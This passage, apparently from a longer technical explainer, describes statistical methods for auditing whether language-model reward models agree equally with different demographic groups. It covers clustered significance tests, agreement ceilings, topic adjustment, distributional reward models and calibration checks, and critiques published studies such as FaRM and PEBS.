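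A rough correction to the significance tests divides each test statistic by the design effect. The p-value for the 16.1-point religion gap, the largest in the study, rises from 0.0002 to about 0.3. The p-value for the location result for RM-Mistral-7B rises from less than 10⁻¹⁸ to about 0.00001, which is still strong evidence. So some of these models probably agree more with people in some parts of the world than in others, but the much larger religion gaps may be mostly noise.

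The 10-point figure is an assumption, and it may be too high. It would also predict an education gap of about 8 points, while the observed gaps average 4.4. PRISM links every rating to a participant, so researchers could measure the variation between people directly.

More labels from the same people would help only a little. With a standard deviation of 10 points between individuals, an average over three people has a standard error of at least 5.8 points, however many pairs they judge. A more precise estimate of how well a reward model serves Sikhs therefore requires recruiting more Sikhs.

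To get accurate margins of error, the auditor can use a bootstrap that draws people at random, each with all their pairs, and recalculates the rates each time. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, apply the same principle to test items. They compare sentences that differ only in a pronoun and resample all comparisons built from the same template together. If many people judge the same pairs, the auditor should resample both people and pairs, because an unusual pair affects everyone who judged it.

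### Testing many groups at once

Nine models and nine attributes make 81 tests. If no group differed from any other, about four tests would reach the 5% level by chance. In fact, 58 reached it. Li and colleagues report no correction for the number of tests, but one can be applied to their p-values. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common method, divides the 5% threshold by 81 and leaves 37 significant results.

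The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{0.05\,k}{L}$$

The auditor then reports the first $k$ results. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the expected share of false findings among those reported below 5%, and in this study it leaves 57 findings. The number of tests is therefore a much smaller problem here than clustering. The corrections also assume the p-values are valid, so an auditor has to deal with clustering first.

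In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) developed a more careful testing procedure for a different question. They changed prompts or responses in ten ways, such as adding typos, swapping in synonyms or translating a response, and checked whether 26 reward models became less confident in the better response. They compared each model's confidence on the same pair before and after the change. To calculate a p-value, they randomly flipped the signs of these differences many times and counted how often the result was at least as extreme as the real one. They also used a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that adjusts each test's threshold according to how likely a real effect seems. The "groups" in this correction are kinds of textual change, not groups of people.

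Zang and colleagues count a failure only if it is both statistically significant and larger than a margin set in advance, a rule that also works well for an audit of people. A reward model audit needs the margin because large samples make trivial differences significant. An auditor might decide beforehand that gaps under 3 points don't matter, then report a problem only if the evidence shows a larger gap. If both groups judged the same pairs, the auditor can also compare the model's results for the two groups pair by pair, which removes differences in difficulty.

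They also found that translating the responses significantly reduced confidence on general chat prompts in 22 of the 26 models. People who use a chatbot in other languages may therefore get less reliable scores even if they have the same preferences as everyone else, so language is one place to look for group differences.

### How high a group's score could be

No reward model can agree fully with a group whose members disagree with one another. If a share $p$ of the group prefers the more popular response in a pair, then $p$ is the best possible agreement rate on that pair. The average of $p$ over all pairs is the group's agreement ceiling.

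The auditor can estimate the ceiling from how often two members of the group agree. On one pair, that chance is $a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If every pair splits in the same proportions, solving for $p$ gives

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Suppose that two members of group A agree on 80% of response pairs and two members of group B on 70%. The ceilings are then about 89% and 82%. A reward model that agrees with A 80% of the time and with B 76% of the time reaches 90% of A's ceiling and 93% of B's, even though its raw agreement is 4 points higher for A. These rates mean that it ranks A's more popular response first on 89% of pairs and B's on 91%.

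The ceiling estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal splits. Suppose A's members are unanimous on 60% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 40%. Two members still agree 80% of the time, but A's ceiling is also 80%, which the reward model has already reached. In general, the ceiling lies somewhere between $a$ and the value from the formula. To narrow this range, the auditor needs several labels from each group on the same pairs.

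Small panels make groups look more united than they are. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, has five raters per pair and recommends reporting a model's accuracy beside human benchmarks. One is the average share of raters who sided with their panel's majority, which was 74.1%. Choosing at random would produce an average majority of 69% in panels of five and 75% in panels of three. If opinion split in the same proportions on every pair, a 74.1% average majority in panels of five would mean that a model could match individual raters' choices at most about 69% of the time.

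A group with fewer raters per pair will seem to have a higher ceiling. The auditor can avoid this by using the same number of raters for every group, or by finding the majority choice with half of the raters and measuring how often the other half agrees with it. The second method tends to give a ceiling that is slightly too low, because the first half's majority choice sometimes differs from the whole group's.

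Scoring a model against a ceiling can also make it look better. In *TripScore* (2025), a system for judging travel plans matched human judgments 60.3% of the time. After correcting for human error, the paper estimates that the system matches the true answer 68.9% of the time. It then divides this by the estimated accuracy of a typical annotator, 83.9%, and reports that the system achieves 82.1% of the "human reliability ceiling". The 60.3%, 68.9% and 82.1% figures all describe the same performance. The correction also assumes that each item has one right answer and that people miss it at random, which poorly describes a group with mixed preferences. An audit should always give the raw agreement rate first.

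A low ceiling doesn't always excuse a low score. If group B's members disagree on 30% of pairs because each answers almost at random on close pairs, no reward model could do much better. But B might contain two factions that each answer consistently, which the auditor could detect by having members label the same pairs again. If members disagree with one another on 30% of pairs but with their own earlier labels on only 5%, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between them. Dividing by the ceiling would then hide a conflict within B, so the auditor should split the group and score the factions separately.

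An auditor can also estimate the ceiling for a group by training a reward model for it. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a model trained on everyone's labels, which tends to follow the majority, and continues training it on the minority's labels alone. An auditor could test such a model on new labels from that group and compare it with the model under audit. The group model's score is only a lower bound on the ceiling, since a small group may not supply enough data to reach it.

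### When groups ask different questions

PRISM participants mostly wrote their own prompts, so a gap in agreement rates between two groups may come from what they asked. Suppose a reward model agrees with each group on 75% of pairs from everyday conversations and 60% of pairs from controversial ones. A group whose pairs are 80% everyday and 20% controversial gets an agreement rate of 72%, and a group with the opposite mix gets 63%. The gap is 9 points, although the model agrees with both groups equally often on each kind of conversation.

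To remove this effect, the auditor can calculate each group's rate separately for each topic $t$ and then give the topics the same weights $w_t$ for every group:

$$\alpha_{\text{adj}}(s) = \sum_t w_t\, \alpha(s,t)$$

In PRISM, the broad type of conversation probably explains little of the gap between large groups. Across age groups, for example, 38% to 43% of exchanges came from conversations with no set theme. At the rates above, a 5-point difference in that share would create a gap of less than 1 point. But the three people with only some primary schooling had 79% of their exchanges in such conversations. The broad types are also a poor guide to subject, since one person's conversation with no set theme can be about cooking and another's about immigration.

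An audit should report both the raw and the adjusted rate, because they can reveal problems with different fixes. If older users ask mostly about health, and the reward model is bad at ranking answers about health, then it serves older users worse. The raw rate shows this because it measures how well the model handles what each group asks. Fixing it may only need more prompts about health. The adjusted rate shows whether the model treats the groups differently on the same topics, which would call for different labelers.

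A breakdown by topic can also reveal failures that cancel out in an overall score. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the leading reward models they studied avoided stereotypes about race and religion but preferred stereotypical text about gender and professions, so an overall bias score near zero was misleading. Similarly, a reward model could agree with two groups at the same overall rate but often disagree with one on religion and with the other on health.

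Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* that tests using identical prompts miss unfairness because people in different groups ask different things. They chose researchers in eight fields, such as physics and economics, as stand-ins for users. For each field, they gave eight reward models 2,000 prompts that each contained a paper's title and asked for its abstract, with the real abstract as the response. Every model's average scores differed significantly between fields, which Song and colleagues call unfairness.

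A lower average score for economics than for physics doesn't show that the reward model ranks answers to economists' questions worse, because scores for different prompts have no shared zero point. The study also has no preferences from economists or physicists to compare the rankings with.

Their measure of unfairness divides the largest difference between fields by the average score, so it depends on the same arbitrary zero point. It is 263% for one model and −112% for another. In a cross-check with a similar weakness, Li and colleagues compared average rewards for public statements from seven countries. Italian statements scored 2.24 and Australian ones 0.65, but these were different statements from different institutions.

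The best solution is for every group to judge the same pairs, as many participants did in the Community Alignment dataset. An auditor could collect some prompts from each group and show all of them to everyone.

### Scoring opinions instead of responses

Another kind of audit measures which group's opinions a reward model scores highest. Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of a given group would, in at most 50 words, and then scored the answers. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.33, compared with −7.08 for a Muslim and −7.23 for a Buddhist. The questions were the same for every group, so the scores are comparable. But no Buddhist wrote or approved the Buddhist answers, so the differences may partly reflect how well or how stereotypically GPT-4o writes in each role.

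Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used real survey answers instead. For each question, Elle gave the reward model the text of the question, the list of choices and one of the choices as the answer, and repeated this for every choice. A softmax then turns the scores into a distribution of opinions:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

The alignment between the reward model and a group is 1 minus the distance between their distributions, scaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over the questions. Elle measured distance one way for answers with a natural order, such as "very likely" to "not at all likely", and another way for answers without one.

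Elle tested seven reward models on PRISM and on OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Alignment with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. Alignment varied much more between models than between groups, but the order of the groups was often similar across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, and alignment was highest with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

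This consistency is weak for some attributes. The rank correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for US citizenship. On PRISM, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.66 across attributes.

The size of the alignment scores means even less, because the softmax depends on how widely a model spreads its rewards. Suppose people choose between four unordered answers in the proportions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A reward model that ranks the answers in this order, with scores 2 points apart, gets an alignment of 0.55. Dividing all its scores by ten raises the alignment to 0.89 without changing the order. A model that gives all four answers the same score gets 0.80. Ghazaryan and Dönmez avoid comparing the size of reward differences across models because each model has its own scale.

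Spread might also explain why different models rank the groups similarly. A reward model whose scores differ little produces a nearly even distribution, which matches any group whose members are divided. Groups with more extreme political views, whose answers are probably more uniform, did rank poorly in Elle's results. To check this, an auditor could calculate each group's alignment with a perfectly even distribution and compare the resulting ranking with the reward model's.

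Even a perfect measure of this kind would not show whether people's survey answers reflect their preferences for a chatbot's responses. A Pew question might ask whether a more diverse population will be good for the country. Someone who thinks it will be bad doesn't necessarily want a chatbot to say so, and may prefer a balanced summary of the evidence, which is not among the survey's options. Reward models also learn from responses to users' requests, so a bare survey option is an unusual input, and its score may depend on wording or length. Elle found that the rankings were stable across prompt formats, but tested this on only one question.

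Opinion scores are still useful for finding subjects on which a reward model leans one way, though they can't show on their own that the model serves a group badly. If the model strongly prefers one side's answer on abortion, for example, the auditor can collect people's choices between realistic responses on abortion and calculate how often the model agrees with each group's choices.

Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding to the prompt a description of a group, an instruction to answer as a member of that group, or a survey question with the group as its answer. None of these reliably improved alignment with the group, and most models did better without them. An auditor therefore can't use a prompt that mentions a group as a substitute for labelers from that group. But the seven models date from around 2023, and newer generative reward models that follow written instructions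 may respond differently.

### Equal scores from serving everyone worse

A small agreement gap doesn't show that a reward model is good for anyone. A model that chose at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap. In the 60/40 example, the original model agrees with group A 100% of the time and with group B 70% of the time. Suppose a developer replaces it with one that sides with each group on half of the contested pairs but also misranks 21% of the pairs on which everyone agrees. The new model agrees with both groups 70% of the time. The gap has fallen from 30 points to zero, but group A is much worse off and group B is no better off.

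*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) found something similar after removing layers from a speech recognition model to reduce the computation it needs. Heavy pruning narrowed the gap between age groups, but only because the error rate for the oldest speakers, already the highest, rose more slowly than the rates for other ages. Light pruning improved the overall error rate but raised the rate for Black speakers, already the highest of any ethnic group at 27.2%, by 0.9 points.

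The same concern applies to FaRM (Fair Reward Modeling), the repair method that Li and colleagues propose. It takes pairs of answers written from different groups' perspectives that the reward model scores very differently, and trains the model to score them alike. Its loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a_1) - r_\theta(x,a_2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

The first term penalizes any difference between the two scores, and the second penalizes moving the model's parameters $\theta$ away from their original values $\theta_0$. Li and colleagues acknowledge that without the second term, a reward model that gives every response the same score would be a perfect solution.

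They tested FaRM on two reward models and measured general quality with RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better response:

| | Gemma-based, before | After | Llama-based, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement gap (points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Difficult chat | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
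| Reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

The gaps shrank by more than 40%, but every quality score fell, by up to 11 points. In the chat category, the Llama-based model's error rate more than doubled, from 8.4% to 18.2%. Li and colleagues call the drop in quality a slight compromise. They tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the model that did best on the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new data.

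Replacing the Llama-based model's rankings with coin flips on 44% of pairs would have reduced its gap as much as FaRM did. It would also have lowered the RewardBench chat score to about 73, well below FaRM's 81.8, so FaRM probably does more than add noise. But RewardBench pairs may be easier than PRISM pairs, where small score changes could reverse many close rankings. Li and colleagues say that agreement improved for groups the models had served poorly and may have fallen slightly for some others. They don't publish each group's agreement rates before and after, so readers can't tell how much of the reduction in the gap came from those improvements.

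*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds fairness into the original training instead of repairing a finished model. It requires the chance of ranking a pair correctly to be about the same for every group, either overall or after accounting for certain other attributes. The 70/70 model would satisfy a requirement of equal rates alone. Such a requirement is also a problem when groups have different ceilings. If A's ceiling is 89% and B's is 82%, a reward model can have equal rates only by agreeing with A less often than it could, even when this doesn't increase its agreement with B.

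To catch this, an auditor comparing two versions of a reward model should list each group's agreement rate under both versions, not just the gap between groups. The unanimity test also helps, because settling conflicts more fairly should not make the model misrank more of the pairs on which everyone agrees. If those errors rise as the gap shrinks, the developer has made the model worse for everyone on those pairs.

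## Checking whether the score shows that people are divided

Group agreement rates depend only on which response the reward model scores higher, so they don't measure the size of the gap, which determines how confident the prediction is. Suppose labelers split 55/45 on one pair and agree unanimously on another. If a reward model scores the more popular response 3 points higher in both pairs, its scores imply a 95% chance that a labeler prefers that response. A second model also scores it 3 points higher in the unanimous pair but only 0.2 points higher in the divided one, which implies a 55% chance. Each group's agreement rate is the same for both models. But if a chatbot starts by giving the two responses in the divided pair equally often, training with $\beta = 1$ makes it give the more popular one 95% of the time under the first model and 55% under the second.

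### How confident reward models are on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on merged labels and on all individual labels, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They also tested two larger published models, Skywork and NVIDIA's Nemotron, but only on MultiPref, because both had been trained on HelpSteer2. The table shows the average lead each model gave to the response it scored higher. For Bradley-Terry models and Skywork, the lead is a probability. For Nemotron and the regression models, which learn to predict 1-to-5 ratings, it is a difference in score.

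| Reward model | Test pairs | Labelers agree | Most labelers call it a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | MultiPref | 84% | 76% |
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | MultiPref | 79% | 66% |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | MultiPref | 67% | 58% |
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% |
| Nemotron | MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 |
| Regression, merged labels | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
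| Regression, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Training on all labels lowered confidence everywhere, including on pairs where labelers agreed. Each probability is the one the model assigns to the response it prefers, so it can't fall below 50%. The 58% on ties is close to that minimum, while Skywork's 76% is well above it.

Even after training on all labels, leads were similar on diverging pairs and on pairs where labelers agreed. The regression model trained on merged labels had an average lead of 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on pairs where each response had a labeler who considered it significantly better. Some of this confidence may be justified, since a 3–1 vote can count as diverging, and a good prediction for that pair would give the majority's choice 75%.

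A more direct test is whether a small lead signals a divided pair. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed one. The Bradley-Terry and regression models they trained scored between 0.438 and 0.489, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a small lead did not indicate a divided pair.

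AI judges, which compare two responses directly, had the same problem. One picked a winner on 73% of the MultiPref pairs where labelers agreed and on 76% of those where they were most divided. Similarly, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that one 70-billion-parameter reward model's rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.246 on 500 items to 0.108 on the 325 most disputed. Some of that fall is probably unavoidable, because average ratings on disputed items tend to lie closer together.

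### Predicting a spread as well as a score

One remedy is to have the reward model predict how much people's valuations of a response vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as distributional preference learning. In the simpler of their two versions, the model gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which describe a normal distribution of values across hidden contexts, such as different labelers. To predict a comparison, it takes the chance that a value drawn from response $a$'s distribution exceeds one drawn independently from response $b$'s. The loss when a labeler prefers $a$ is

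$$-\ln \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of labelers prefer $a$. With standard deviations of 2, it predicts 64%. The other version, the categorical model, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced values instead of assuming a normal curve.

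To summarize hidden disagreement over a whole dataset, the researchers used

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

This is the share of the variation in value that comes from differences between responses. The rest comes from hidden context. They tried it on the dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons:

| Training data | Mean and variance | Categorical |
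|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture without information about which instruction applied to each pair. However, 0.53 indicates mixed objectives in one column and a single objective in the other, so no fixed cutoff can separate the two cases. An auditor needs a comparison dataset and the same type of model for both datasets. The measure also counts random inconsistency as hidden context. In the 60/40 example, the population with two factions and the one with a shared weak preference produce the same labels, so their $r^2$ would also be the same.

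Zhang and colleagues modified the mean-and-variance model to allow one labeler's valuations of similar responses to be correlated, and to learn from ties and the strength of preferences. The modified model treats a difference in value under 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. It flags divided pairs by comparing the gap between the means with the two standard deviations. They also trained a model to predict the distribution of labelers' 1-to-5 ratings.

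| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, merged labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 version | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
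| Mean and variance, modified | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The reported gain of 0.16 is the difference between the best distributional model on each dataset and the best single-score model that the researchers trained on it. On MultiPref, the distributional model was no less accurate. On HelpSteer2, the model with the largest gain was slightly less accurate, and the modified mean-and-variance model gained only 0.09. If 11% of the MultiPref test pairs were strongly divided, as in the full dataset, each AUROC on MultiPref has a margin of error of about 0.08. The gain is therefore probably real, but an AUROC of 0.615 is too low to tell whether a particular pair is divided.

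Such a model is more useful for choosing what people should check. Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts in WildBench, a chatbot benchmark, by how divisive the model predicted the responses would be, then read the top 50. For 21 of these prompts, some responses complied and others refused. Eight of the 50 were unclear.

### What the predicted variance means

A large predicted variance doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree a lot. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer one response to another. A model can fit this with means 0.36 apart and standard deviations of 1, or with means 3.6 apart and standard deviations of 10. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number never changes a predicted preference. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine the size of the variance,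 however many labels a developer collects. Rescaling doesn't change the $r^2$ measure, because the multiplier cancels out. Zhang and colleagues' fixed cutoffs for slight and significant preferences set a scale, provided labelers use those words consistently.

Fang and colleagues solve the problem with "anchors", extra labels that say whether a single response passes a low and a high quality threshold. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of people who think it passes thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

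$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

With the threshold for "acceptable" at 0 and for "good" at 1, a response that 84% of people find acceptable and 50% find good has a mean and standard deviation of 1. If only 69% find it acceptable and 50% still find it good, the mean stays at 1 but the standard deviation doubles to 2.

In the experiments, though, the anchors came from AI systems. The researchers scored each response with Skywork or a DeepSeek model and recorded whether the score passed each threshold. The learned variance may therefore partly reflect how hard those scores are to predict, rather than how divided people are.

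For models trained on MultiPref, anchors from the smaller DeepSeek model raised accuracy on RewardBench to 80.4%, from 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. With training data from HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, PPE-P accuracy rose slightly and the predicted probabilities improved. But these benchmarks test which response people prefer, so they don't show whether the variance is higher when people disagree more. To check that, an auditor could use "Is this response acceptable?" as one anchor and add the question "Is it good?"

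A normal curve also has only one peak, so it describes two camps poorly. In the college-aid example, the value of the grant information has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. A normal curve with those values implies that 1% of users lose at least 9 units, but nobody loses more than 1. This becomes a problem if a developer scores responses by a low percentile, which Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest as a way to avoid risky responses. Their categorical model ranked a jailbroken response above a safe one in 32% of cases when it scored responses by the mean, and in 13% when it used the first percentile. If a developer used a normal curve, scoring by a low percentile would penalize the response with the grant information for harm it doesn't cause.

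*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) doesn't assume that the reward distribution has a particular shape. Its model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a reward. Repeating this many times produces a distribution that can have several peaks. Wang and colleagues report that the distributions became more multi-peaked as human disagreement grew. But when the model learns from preference pairs, its developers have to invent the rewards. They set targets one point apart and centered on zero, so the preferred response gets 0.5 and the rejected one gets −0.5. If the same pair had conflicting labels, each response would get both targets, so two peaks could appear even if all the labelers share one weak preference.

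### Adjusting the score for each labeler

If a dataset records who gave each rating, a developer can model individual labelers as well as the overall spread. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this by converting the reward model's score $r$ into a prediction of labeler $j$'s rating:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha_j r + \beta_j + \text{error}$$

The offset $\beta_j$ describes how generously the person rates, and the slope $\alpha_j$ how strongly their ratings respond to the score. (This $\beta_j$ is unrelated to the drift penalty.) A few ratings can't determine these values precisely, so the method pulls each estimate toward the population average. The weight on a person's own slope is

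$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of slopes between people and $V_j$ is the uncertainty in this person's estimate. If the two are equal, the result is halfway between the person's own slope and the average. The method does the same for offsets.

For 1,394 PRISM participants, this reduced the typical prediction error by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale. Adjusting only the offsets gave a 7.5% reduction, so most of the improvement came from knowing how generously each person rates. Demographics predicted the offsets poorly. Of six traits, only gender was significantly related to them, and it explained just 1.8% of their variance.

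Pair accuracy stayed at 68.34% because every slope was positive, and a positive slope can weaken or strengthen someone's predicted preference but can't reverse it. In the 60/40 example, PEBS would still predict that everyone in group B prefers group A's choice on the contested pairs. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a lower rating error as evidence that the model represents minorities better. Raj also found that predictions got worse for 28% of participants, and warns that the method pulls estimates more strongly toward the average for people with few ratings, who may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. On HelpSteer2 coherence ratings, PEBS made predictions much worse with two of the four base models.

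### A calibration test

An auditor can check a reward model's confidence without retraining it. A model is calibrated if, among pairs where it predicts that 70% of people prefer its top response, about 70% do. The test has four steps:

1. Collect labels on the same pairs from people drawn from the reference population, keeping every label and recording each person's group.
2. Convert each score difference to a probability, using $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ for a Bradley-Terry model.
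3. Sort the pairs into bins by the predicted probability for the model's higher-scoring response, such as 50–60% and 60–70%.
4. In each bin, compare the average prediction with the share of labels that favor that response, first overall and then by group.

Generative reward models may need a different second step. The auditor can ask the model for a probability or run it many times, showing the responses in both orders. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that three AI judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the responses were swapped. Developers can also train a judge to state probabilities. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) did this with labels from another language model, because most datasets have too few labelers per pair to give reliable vote shares. The auditor should therefore check the resulting probabilities against people's votes.

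Suppose one bin contains 100 pairs with an average prediction of 90%, and that 12 people from group A and eight from group B judge each pair:

| | Labels | Model's prediction | Chose the model's top response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 90% | 72% |
| Group A | 1,200 | 90% | 95% |
| Group B | 800 | 90% | 37.5% |

The model is 18 points too confident overall. It slightly underestimates group A's support, while most of group B's labels favor the other response. If vote shares vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of pairs alone gives the 72% a margin of error of about 4 points. The auditor should resample both people and pairs to get the full margin.

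A developer could correct the overall figure by dividing all scores by about 2.3, which turns a prediction of 90% into 72%. The rankings, every group agreement rate, and the 57.5-point gap between the groups' votes would stay the same. The correction would also have no effect on the chatbot if the developer then divided $\beta$ by 2.3, because the optimum depends only on $r/\beta$.

Rescaling also can't teach a model which pairs labelers disagree on. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) gives an example from a cyberbullying study in which five people rated the severity of each comment. When the raters disagreed, a rescaled model still put most of its probability on one severity level, while a model trained on the full distribution of labels matched the spread of their ratings more closely.

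The 72% could also arise either because people split 72/28 on every pair, or because they unanimously favor the model's choice on 72% of pairs and unanimously reject it on the other 28%. In the second case, people don't disagree with each other, and the model is wrong on 28% of pairs. One label per pair is enough to estimate the 72%, but telling these cases apart takes at least two, because two random labelers would agree about 60% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

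A model that predicts 72% for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the average vote is 72%. It passes the test, but its scores don't show which pairs divide people. The auditor should therefore also report an AUROC for divided pairs, or check that vote shares rise clearly from the lowest bin to the highest.

An auditor who compares predictions with vote shares pair by pair needs to correct for small panels. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer one response in a pair, and $n$ people vote. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a perfect model then has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$, which is 0.06 for a 60/40 split and four labelers. The auditor can estimate this error from the observed vote share $\hat p$ as $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$, then subtract the average of these estimates from the model's average squared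 error.

Few public datasets suit the test. Jha points out that no two people in PRISM rated the same item. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts label each pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A model that predicted 50% for the pairs where the groups disagreed would look well calibrated, even though the votes split exactly between experts and crowdworkers. Some of these disagreements are probably due to chance, since each group has only two people per pair. The Community Alignment prompts with at least ten labelers are a better starting point.

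### Why a correct split doesn't settle what to do

A calibrated prediction gives the share of people who prefer each response, but doesn't identify them. Suppose two pairs of responses each split people 60/40. The same 40% might be outvoted both times, or a different 40% might be outvoted each time, so that 80% of people are outvoted once. An auditor can distinguish these cases by breaking the votes down by group, but only if they have recorded the right groups.

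The same limit applies to Halpern and colleagues' method, which replaces a single reward model with several. They count a set of models as calibrated if the share of models that prefer a response matches the share of people who do. In the 60/40 example, a set would meet this standard if it gave 60% of the weight to a model that follows group A and 40% to one that follows group B. But many other sets would match the same votes, including some with models that combine opinions no real person holds together.

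In experiments that trained sets of up to eight models on four datasets, two to four models often matched the votes better than any single model could. This comparison counts a single model's choice as a 100% prediction, so its squared error is at least 0.16 on a pair where the votes split 60/40. A Bradley-Terry model that predicts 60% would have no error on that pair. The advantage of having several models is that each can be used to train a chatbot with a consistent point of view.

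Halpern and colleagues suggest that a developer show users several answers, pick the model that fits a user's stated preferences, or choose a model at random in proportion to its weight. For highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. If the prompt is unclear, the chatbot could ask what the user meant, but an AI judge may penalize it for doing so. When Zhang and colleagues checked WildBench, responses that asked for clarification lost in five of six cases. A vote between two responses also can't show whether people on both sides would accept a third.
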